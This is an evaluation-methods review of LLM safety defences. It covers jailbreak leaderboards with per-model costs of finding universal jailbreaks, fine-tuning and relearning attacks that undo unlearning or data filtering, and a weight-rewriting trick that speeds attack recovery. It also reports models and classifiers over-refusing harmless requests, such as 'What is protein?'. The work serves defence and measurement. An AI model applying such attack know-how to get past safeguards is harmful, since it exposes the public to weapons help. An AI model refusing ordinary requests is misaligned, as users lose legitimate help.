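Fixed prompt sets cost little to run, and other teams can use the same prompts on later models and get comparable results. But developers can train on published prompts, or on similar ones, and a defence fitted to the test can then outscore a better one. Scale AI has published 500 of its prompts and keeps others private. The company Gray Swan keeps all the test items private for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for new models. Keeping items private stops developers from training on those exact items, but the items can still go out of date as attackers invent new methods.

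Adaptive tests avoid this problem, but their results are harder to compare. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences adaptively and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, while the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. However, they followed a different procedure for each defence and warn that their figures do not rank the defences. If a tester works for two days on one defence and two weeks on another, the second may look worse only because it was attacked for longer. The results are also hard for a second team to check. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that companies update closed models without announcing it, so the system that the first team broke may no longer exist.

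One compromise is to run the same search program against every defence instead of the same prompts. The program finds different prompts for each defence, so the test adapts to its target to some extent, and other teams can repeat it. However, a developer can build a defence that defeats the program without stopping a human attacker. Researchers working on image classifiers adopted this compromise some years ago, and it worked fairly well for them.

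### The precedent from image classifiers

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. In the early 2010s researchers discovered that changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier give the wrong answer. Researchers then published many defences, but most failed when others tested them properly. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from leading conferences and journals that adaptive attacks later defeated.

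In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. A classifier fails on an image if any of the four changes its answer. RobustBench, a public ranking that Croce and others launched the same year, applied the package to every entry. It excluded defences that relied on randomness or on components that block the calculations an attack depends on, because these can make a classifier harder to test without making it more robust. The organisers also accepted outsiders' results from adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a particular defence, when these showed that AutoAttack had overestimated a defence's robustness.

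The standard worked because everyone had agreed on the problem. A common rule let the attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual brightness scale, so every defence faced the same set A. Changes that small leave a picture of a cat looking like a cat, so any new answer counts as an error without a judge having to decide. Attack programs were reliably strong because they could follow the classifier's gradients, which indicate how each pixel affects the answer. Testers could also check an attack by removing the limit. The attack should then always succeed, since it can swap in a different picture, so it is faulty if it still fails.

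None of this carries over well to text. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so no natural limit on changes separates fair attacks from unfair ones. Rando and colleagues observe that researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Even then, it is unclear what should count as a successful attack. If a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, the response is harmful but exposes no new weakness. Text is also made of separate words, so an attack program cannot change it gradually as it can a pixel. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks often fall well short of complete success even on models with no added defence, and that skilled people still do better. The check with the limit removed is then useless, because an attack might fail either because the defence is strong or because the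 attack is weak.

RobustBench justifies only modest hopes for a similar benchmark for language models. It made defences comparable, but robustness to small pixel changes remains unsolved, and classifiers that resist such changes can still fail when someone shifts the colours.

Schwinn and colleagues propose testing on simpler problems to recover some of the earlier clarity. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden input. The tester would know that a successful attack exists, and anyone could check whether the model had revealed the key. They accept that progress on such problems may not help against real attackers, who face whole systems of filters and monitors. The proposal seems a good way to find out which attack programs are strong enough to use in tests, though a company could not use it to decide which defence to buy.

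### Scoring a defence by what it costs to beat

A test can also measure the effort an attack takes instead of its success rate. Ehghaghi and colleagues take this idea from computer security, which rates systems by how much effort is needed to break them. They count the arithmetic operations an attack uses, including those of any helper model, and report the average number at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. If the attack doesn't succeed on half within the limit of ten steps, they record the number as infinite.

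Their results include a comparison of a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a version that had extra safety training. Costs are in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Original model | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Known prompt templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| Repeated rewriting by a helper model | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Search using the model's gradients | Never reached half | 189.0 |

The extra training made two of the attacks harder and one easier. An attacker who can choose would pick the easiest, and the easiest attack available took about 16% more effort after the training. An average over the three attacks would not show this.

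FAR.AI has applied the idea to commercial models and reported the results in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. In July 2026 they tried all 1,500 on flagship models from four companies, using 360 harmful requests split evenly over five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

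They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as combinations that succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests, and if it passed that round, they tested it on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by an expert | Average spend per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by domain |
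|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206; above $14,200 in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581; above $14,200 in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in all five |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in all five |

The two dollar columns answer different questions. The average is FAR.AI's total spending on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost of the first:

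cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

The team adjusts the last factor for near-duplicates, so that ten variants of a single trick don't count as ten separate weaknesses. They also assume an attacker who discards poor combinations after a quick trial and then confirms a promising one on about 100 requests. Without the quick trial, the estimates for Grok and Gemini rise roughly five- to elevenfold. The ranking is much more robust than the dollar amounts, because the order of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried.

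The choice between the two methods matters more when comparing domains within one model. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), prices a cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24 and calls cyber the model's weakest domain. By the estimated cost of a first jailbreak, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. The adjustment for near-duplicates may explain some of the difference. The announcement also says $58 is enough to draw harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the technical report records no universal biology jailbreak for that model.

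The attacker's skill affects the results more than any of these settings. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's, and for Gemini the figures were 2% and 46%. All of the techniques came from the same pool, so the expert's advantage lay entirely in knowing what to combine. A price based on random search therefore applies to an unskilled attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

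The judge's errors also affect the count. In a check on 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If those error rates were uniform, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a reported 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count.

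The errors cannot be that even, because the team recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for an older model, Grok 4.3. The companies' own systems also blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests to all four models before the model had answered, so the defences there may simply be good. Still, the blank biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are less certain than they look in the table. The judge is less of a worry for Claude and GPT, because human labellers read 200 responses from earlier models in those two families and, after a second review, found no successes at all, so the judge had none to miss.

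### What finding nothing is worth

Nobody can divide a budget by zero jailbreaks, so for a blank result Timm and colleagues report a lower bound. Suppose a share p of all combinations works. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is

(1 − p)^1000

which is 5% when p is about 0.003. After 1,000 failures, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about three combinations in 1,000 work, and that an attacker drawing at random would have to try more than 330 on average. Timm and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to arrive at $14,200.

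The bound depends on how many combinations the tester tried. If the team had tried 2,000 without success, the figure would have roughly doubled, even though the models would be no safer. The bound is also the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break. Because it concerns an average, an attacker could also succeed much sooner. If three combinations in 1,000 did work, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100.

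Above all, the bound covers only random search through one pool of techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses because they considered them too expensive to run across so many combinations and requests. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave says that breaking the strongest models takes a determined expert weeks. At an assumed $100 an hour, two weeks of full-time work would cost $8,000, less than the supposed minimum. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from August 2026, reports a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

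FAR.AI published the leaderboard with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily found combination of these techniques reliably gets help with the five kinds of harm. It does not present the leaderboard as a certificate of safety. Timm and colleagues state that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, because the standard omits many attacks and all other harms. They also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They use the dollar figures to compare models, not to estimate what an attacker without their tools would pay. Failing the standard is much more informative than passing it, since several companies already run defences that stop these attacks.

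The usual complaint about fixed sets of attacks is that developers can train against them, but this isn't a problem for a minimum standard like this one. If developers train their models against all 67 techniques, the standard will have achieved its purpose. It will then no longer distinguish between models, and FAR.AI will need harder attacks to do so.

FAR.AI promised regular updates but appears to have published no new edition by early December 2026, and the companies have moved on to newer models. Gray Swan's tracker is more current. It lists a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons as having a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are success rates, not prices, so they can't be added to the July table.

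Some testers measure expert time instead of money. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on work at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that for some models the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, although the testers eventually broke every system. Hours reflect skill better than query fees do, but they depend on who is doing the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, doesn't use prices. Its draft framework of November 2026 rates how easy a jailbreak is to find and to use, each from zero to three, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The evidence may not support a finer scale, but one this coarse would make it hard to tell two strong defences apart.

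### Queries, training steps and dollars

A benchmark for the whole lifecycle would have to compare an attacker who sends prompts with one who retrains the model. Counting arithmetic operations makes this possible in principle. By the rule that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations to process a token, and twice as many again for the backward pass that training adds. Training on D tokens therefore takes about

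6 × N × D operations

O'Brien and colleagues attacked filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that takes about 12.6 million trillion operations, not counting the extra runs needed to find good training settings. Prompt templates succeeded on half of the requests to Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about that size, after 22.8 trillion operations. The fine-tuning attack therefore takes more than 500,000 times as much computation.

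The gap looks quite different in dollars. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish the training in about nine hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost under $30, which is less than FAR.AI's average spend on a jailbreak for Grok 4.5. The jailbreak on Qwen2.5-7B would take the same chip a fraction of a second, so computing power hardly limits an attacker in either case. Skill, access and the risk of losing an account probably matter more, and counting operations doesn't measure any of them.

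Some attacker resources cannot substitute for others. An outsider cannot retrain a model whose weights are private, however much they spend on computing, unless they steal the weights. Poisoning a pre-training corpus takes very little computing power, but the attacker has to get documents into the corpus. Attackers' gains also differ in how long they last, since a company can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall weights it has released.

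*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of units by using a ratio. It measures the effort per successful jailbreak in whatever unit suits the attack, then divides it by the effort needed against the same model with no defence. Its defence cut the average success rate of seven multi-turn attacks from 74.9% to 14.5%. If every attempt took the same effort, the ratio would be 74.9/14.5, or about 5, and would add nothing to the two success rates. It adds information when the defence also makes each attempt longer.

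The units cancel, so anyone can also calculate such a ratio for a fine-tuning defence. But a fivefold increase in the cost of an attack from $10 to $50 would deter almost nobody, while one from $10,000 to $50,000 might deter many. A company choosing between defences at different stages needs to know the amounts as well as the ratio, and which attackers it wants to deter.

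## What a defence costs in usefulness and money

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so a comparison of defences has to measure how each one affects the model's usefulness and how much money it costs, as well as how many attacks it prevents.

| Cost | How testers measure it |
|---|---|
| Lost capability (a particular concern with tamper-resistant models) | Accuracy on general tests without the defence, minus accuracy with it |
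| Over-refusal | Share of harmless requests that the model or its filter declines |
| Delay | Average response time with the defence, minus average response time without it |
| Computation | Extra processing or memory, often as a percentage of what the model itself uses |
| Training expense | Chip time, data and staff, paid again for each new model |

Lost capability and over-refusal can be hard to tell apart. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers passed flagged queries to an older, weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic said the classifiers would sometimes flag harmless requests and triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The question "What is protein?" triggered them, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A test that counts refusals would miss this loss of capability, because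 the user still gets an answer.

Safeguards can lower a model's capability scores. Logan Kelly, writing on the site of the software vendor Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, with its public safeguards. The same model scored 60.9% with the safeguards meant for trusted customers, so it completed about one-twelfth fewer tasks with the public ones.

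### Measuring over-refusal

Models tend to refuse harmless requests that look harmful, which is called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Testers collect such requests, send them to a model and count the refusals. Unlike most other measures, this works for a defence at any stage. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which begins alignment during pre-training, reports over-refusal on two common collections, XSTest and OR-Bench. Researchers also use OR-Bench for guard models.

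The older collections have become too easy. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran several of them on six commercial models in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's 250 prompts, so the best and worst differed by six prompts. Newer collections still separate the models, with refusal rates of 6.2% to 32.8% on OR-Bench-Hard and 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject.

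A refusal can also come from the provider's classifier before the model has written anything. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2% of prompts, the lowest rate of the six models. But a classifier blocked another 17.4%, which moves Opus 5 to fourth-lowest when those are included. Someone studying the model's training would want the lower figure, while a customer would care about the total. Jordan also found that searching for refusal phrases gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8% across all the collections, compared with 20.9% when two language models judged the responses, because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers.

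None of these rates predicts how often ordinary users will be refused, because the prompts were chosen for looking suspicious. Most are also single messages, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that false refusals were especially common in longer conversations.

### Operating points

A guard model typically gives each request a score and flags anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Each threshold setting is called an operating point and has its own detection rate (the share of attacks flagged) and false-alarm rate (the share of harmless requests flagged).

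If one guard detects 90% of attacks and another 80%, the first may just have a lower threshold for flagging requests. To compare them fairly, a tester sets both to the same false-alarm rate. For a rate of 1%, the tester scores 10,000 harmless requests with each guard and sets its threshold so that only the 100 highest scores exceed it. The tester then compares the guards' detection rates at those thresholds.

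The alternative is to compare the guards at every threshold. Many papers do this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless request. But AUROC includes thresholds that no service could use. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) used 12 families of jailbreaks to test detectors that read a model's internal signals. On Llama 3, which of two detectors performs better depends on how many false alarms are allowed.

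| Detector | AUROC | Average detection at a 5% false-alarm target | At a 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, which compares a prompt with stored examples | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, a simple classifier | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |

MTK has a higher AUROC than the probe and catches more attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at 1% the probe catches more than twice as many. A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks of a single kind a defence catches. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one jailbreak family at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%.

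A guard that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will block 100,000 out of 10 million. Suppose the same service also receives 10,000 harmful requests and the guard catches 90% of them. It then blocks 9,000 harmful requests, so about 92% of everything it blocks is harmless. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates that 89.3% of a prompt-injection detector's alarms are correct when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7.0% are correct when one in a thousand is.

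A false-alarm rate also needs a unit. Some guards split a long document into overlapping pieces and flag the whole document if any piece triggers an alarm, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that, for a 2,000-word document with 402 pieces, a rate of 1% per piece becomes 98% per document if errors are independent. For the same reason, a rate of 0.05% per query would affect about 5% of 100-query sessions.

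### Thresholds on new kinds of harmless text

A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on one collection of harmless text may give a very different rate on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to give 5% false alarms on 200 tidy, purpose-written instructions, then applied them to real users' prompts. MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model it protected. Much of its apparent strength had depended on this higher rate. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5% but reduced the average detection rate on Llama 2 from 96.5% to 57.0%.

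The share of harmless prompts that a monitor flags also varies with the traffic. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set seven monitors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from one public chatbot collection. With the same thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another collection. At 3.6%, the service with 10 million harmless requests would block 360,000 of them instead of the planned 100,000.

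A very strict threshold does not guarantee that a defence will avoid false alarms. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a guard for AI agents used a threshold that produced no alarms on 192 harmless replies. On 192 new harmless replies, with different tasks and formats, it flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of another's. For the first model, the strict threshold also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to one.

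Testers should therefore choose the threshold on one sample and report the false-alarm rate on a different one, but many do not. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% thresholds on the same harmless data it uses for scoring. It acknowledges that this favours the detectors, because operators of a live service have to set thresholds in advance.

### One-off and running costs

Training a defence into a model costs money once per model, while running a filter costs money on every query. The cost of filters has fallen quickly. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites Anthropic's figures of 23.7% extra computation for the first Constitutional Classifiers and roughly 1% for a later version.

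Take an invented case. A training-time defence costs C = $200,000, and a filter costs c = $0.0002 per query, or 1% of a query that costs two cents. Assume that they protect equally well. They break even at

C / c = 200,000 / 0.0002 = 1 billion queries

A service with 10 million queries a day reaches a billion queries in 100 days, and one with a million a day takes almost three years. By then, the slower service's company will probably have replaced the model and paid for the training-time defence again. The table shows which option is cheaper over two years.

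| Queries a day | Filter for two years | One model (training costs $200,000) | New model every six months ($800,000) | New model every month ($4.8 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $146,000 | Filter | Filter | Filter |
| 3 million | $438,000 | Training | Filter | Filter |
| 10 million | $1,460,000 | Training | Training | Filter |

What matters is the number of queries each model answers before its replacement. Heavy use favours training, and frequent replacement favours the filter.

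Filters also need upkeep. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier before retraining it. In testing, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology queries to a weaker model. A filter that reads the protected model's internal signals needs checking whenever that model changes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts such a filter as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false-alarm rate. If work on the filter costs F = $50,000 for each new model, the break-even point becomes (C − F) / c, or 750 million queries per model.

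False refusals can cost a company as much as computing does, so a company that compares only computing bills could easily choose the wrong defence. Suppose the filter wrongly refuses an extra 0.1% of all queries compared with the training-time defence, and each refusal loses the company 20 cents of business. That adds $0.0002 to the average query, which doubles the filter's running cost and, ignoring upkeep, halves the break-even point to 500 million queries.

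### Three ways to combine safety and cost

A benchmark with a utility floor excludes defences that lose more than a set amount of usefulness, then ranks the rest by safety. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does this by setting classifiers to refuse 0.1% of a collection of chatbot conversations, then comparing how many jailbreaks they stop. The method is simple, works for defences at any stage, and rules out a model that refuses everything. But where the floor is set can decide which defence ranks higher, as it would with MTK and the linear probe, and defences get no credit for preserving more usefulness than the floor requires. A guard can also meet the floor by flagging almost nothing, so *PIDS-Bench* disregards any threshold at which a detector catches fewer than half of the attacks.

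A trade-off curve plots safety against cost at many settings, so readers can choose among them. Readers can also rule out some options without agreeing on how much each cost matters. Each of the four systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a single point rather than a curve, but readers can compare them in the same way.

| System | Computation, relative to the oldest | Serious jailbreaks found per 100,000 attempts | Live queries refused |
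|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, expensive one if needed | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with a probe as the first check | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The third system does at least slightly better than the first two in every column, so there is no reason to choose either of those. The production system needs about an eighth of the third system's computation but refuses 14 more queries per 100,000. It also had a lower rate of serious jailbreaks, but this is weak evidence that it is more robust, because it had only one, while the third system had five in nearly three times as many attempts. The choice between these two systems therefore depends mainly on whether the company cares more about computation or refusals.

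When two defences' curves cross, neither defence is better overall, and curves become hard to draw or read when there are several kinds of cost. A training-time defence may also have no threshold to adjust, so each point on its curve could require another training run, costing $200,000 in the invented case.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of jailbreak guardrails, used a weighted sum to rank 13 versions of guards and similar defences around Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured security by the attack success rate and the share of attacks that the guard itself let through, efficiency by delay and memory, and utility by the false-alarm rate on OR-Bench. They rescaled each measure so that the best guard got 1 and the worst got 0, then averaged the five.

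No guard did well on everything. GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing before it decides, had the lowest average attack success rate when it checked prompts, at 13.5% compared with 23.7% for the unguarded model. It was also among the slowest and used the most memory. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when it read only the prompt, but under 5% when it also read the response. Reading the response added delay, because the guard had to wait for the model to finish, and the attack success rate was slightly higher (15.8% instead of 14.3%). The review reports one false-alarm rate per guard on each collection and does not compare guards at the same rate, so some of the differences in security may come only from where each guard's threshold was set.

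PromptGuard, a small and fast classifier, came first in the combined ranking, and GuardReasoner's prompt-checking version came last. SmoothLLM and a filter that looks for unusual text ranked above GuardReasoner because they used little memory and added little delay, even though attacks succeeded more often with either of them (30.3% and 23.9%) than with no guard. The ranking also depends on how the measures are weighted. If the attack success rate counted for half of the total and the other four measures shared the rest, Llama Guard's response-checking version would fall from second place to ninth on the published scores.

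Rescaling causes another problem because each score depends on which other guards are compared. Adding one extremely slow guard would push the other guards' delay scores towards 1 and shrink the differences between them, which could reverse the ranking of two guards whose performance had not changed.

Putting every cost in dollars would avoid the rescaling. A weighted sum in dollars is a sensible way to choose a defence against spam or petty fraud, where losses can be measured in money. It works badly for weapons, because the result would depend almost entirely on the dollar value someone assigned to a successful attack. A utility floor is easier to justify for weapons, provided that testers report detection at two or three false-alarm rates so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the choice of rate.

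## Whether defences trained into the weights survive further training

A company that releases its chat model's weights can't apply its guards and monitors to the copies people download. Those copies keep only the defences trained into the weights, and anyone who downloads one can train it further. A defence's durability is the amount of further training it withstands before the unwanted behaviour returns.

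Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a precise version. Let θ be the released weights, A an attack (a training method with all its settings), and ε the average error on a set of harmful examples at which the behaviour counts as recovered. Then

recovery time τ(θ; A) = smallest number of updates after which the expected error is at most ε

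An attacker who can choose among attacks will pick the fastest, so

durability = min τ(θ; A), over all attacks A open to the attacker

A tester tries only some of the possible attacks, so measured durability is likely to be too high. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Casper and colleagues that found large overestimates of this kind. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best defences last several hundred steps.

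Much of the gap can come from a single setting, the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the weights. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from an overlapping team, tested defences at several learning rates. The researchers trained each model on 1,020 questions from WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge used as a proxy for bioweapons expertise. They counted the updates until the model answered more than 60% of 255 other questions correctly, and stopped after 510 updates if it had not. The table shows averages over three runs.

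| Model | Lowest learning rate | Ten times higher | Thirty times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU, which scrambles the model's representation of dangerous text | Not within 510 | 30 | 23 |
| TAR, which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training | Not within 510 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues | Not reported | Not within 510 | 126 |

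RMU and TAR withstood the whole attack at the lowest learning rate but failed in fewer than 70 updates at the higher rates, so testing only at the lowest rate would have been misleading. None of the ten earlier defences in the study held at every rate. The team's own defence, SpecDef, rewrites the weights so that ordinary fine-tuning wrecks the model, and it held at every rate when the rewriting was strong enough. However, the team also proves that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by enlarging the model, so they recommend it against accidental damage but not against a determined attacker.

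### Missing knowledge and refusal

A model may fail to help with a weapon because it lacks the knowledge or because it refuses to share what it knows. Testers check for missing knowledge with exam questions like those in WMDP-Bio. They score refusal by sending harmful requests and having a judge rate how far the model complies.

An exam score cannot be converted into a compliance score. A model that knows the subject but refuses to answer can score high on the exam, which suggests danger, and low on compliance, which suggests safety. A model that lacks the knowledge but answers anyway can show the opposite pattern. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of small models and then asked them health questions. Some answers were fluent but entirely false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease among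 the causes of dry lips. A judge that rates only how specific and convincing a response is could give a high harm score to a false answer about weapons, even though the answer would help nobody.

Hossain and colleagues use 1,350 examples in each of their fine-tuning attacks on refusal, because the attacker only has to change how the model responds. If the model lacks the knowledge an attacker wants, the attacker has to supply it by training on text about the subject.

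### Testing unlearning by relearning

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge of a chosen subject from a finished model. The developer trains the model until it does badly on questions about that subject, but a low score could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it. *PrivUn* points out that the well-known unlearning benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP cannot distinguish these cases, because they assume an attacker who only reads the model's outputs.

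*PrivUn* (2026) calls for a benchmark in which the attacker can also change the model.

A relearning test fine-tunes the unlearned model and then tests it again on the dangerous subject. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes experiments by Łucki and colleagues in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, unrelated to that subject, restored most of the knowledge that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

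Relearning on the subject itself is harder to interpret, because the model may be learning the material afresh. Testers therefore train the model on some questions and score it on others. The size of the rebound in accuracy can also mislead. Suppose one method lowers accuracy to 25% and relearning raises it to 50%. Another lowers it to 45% and relearning raises it to 55%. The second method has the smaller rebound, 10 points against 25, but leaves the attacker with the more accurate model. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods at nearly equal accuracy before the attack and reporting accuracy on unseen questions after it.

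A model may also regain little accuracy after a relearning attack because unlearning broke it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran such an attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The version unlearned with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and the one unlearned with a variant of RMU regained 30. The heavily changed versions that regained little had already collapsed in their general behaviour. A relearning test without a measure of general ability would have ranked those versions as the most durable.

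### Keeping the knowledge out

If it is easier to suppress knowledge in a finished model than to remove it, developers might do better to keep that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens, with a higher proportion of specialised and instructional text in the last 50 billion.

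A language model compiled the keyword list from 24,453 papers on the dangerous subject. The filter flagged any document containing at least two of the listed terms. The stronger version removed every flagged document, 9.36% of those in the last stage. The weaker version used a classifier to restore some of them, which reduced the share removed to 4.96%. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on the same amount.

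A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the subject, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. On a further set of 1,076 questions, they hid the options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

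One study compared filtering with circuit breaking, both alone and combined with a form of adversarial training that perturbs the model's internal signals. Before any attack, circuit breaking was slightly more effective on the multiple-choice questions. Filtering was slightly more effective when the options were hidden, and the filtered models then scored no better than chance. Neither defence did much damage to general ability.

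The team fine-tuned every model on the 24,453 papers for two passes, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They estimated that the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to further training as the earlier defences. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text had undone circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject.

That much training still takes little compute, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They suggest that getting the text is harder. Building the WMDP tests and data sets cost more than $200,000, and these are only stand-ins for the more dangerous material an attacker would need. The suggestion is reasonable but untested, because nobody has measured how much good text an attacker would need.

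Filtering also leaves gaps that more filtering would not close. Filtered models can still use information in the prompt, and they did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions under an attack on their internal representations. Circuit breaking helps with both problems. Models with both defences resisted attacks on their representations better than models with either alone, and they failed to answer even when a passage in the prompt contained the answer. None of the combinations withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the passage. This is unsurprising, since fine-tuning can remove the circuit breaking and the passage supplies the missing knowledge.

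Filtering training data probably works better for withholding knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that another team's models, trained on data filtered for toxic text, were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that a model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique but can pick up rudeness, or willingness to help with anything, from almost any text. They also found that adding false biology to the training data gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

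### How much of the resistance comes from missing knowledge

In the learning-rate tests, the filtered model passed 60% after 126 updates. This count is not comparable with the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' work, because they trained on scientific papers, while Rosati and colleagues trained on exam questions, six at a time, so 126 updates covered about 750 questions. Training on real exam questions may teach a model to exploit the exam, for instance by favouring long answers, as well as teaching it biology. The result still shows that an attacker can raise the score in far fewer than 10,000 steps.

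A more serious objection came in October 2026. Many sets of weights produce exactly the same outputs but can learn at different speeds. An attacker can therefore rewrite a model, with little compute and no data, into an equivalent one that learns faster. Rosati and colleagues did this to the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and compared the result with the unfiltered model after 293 updates on WMDP-Bio questions, using three runs of each.

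| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
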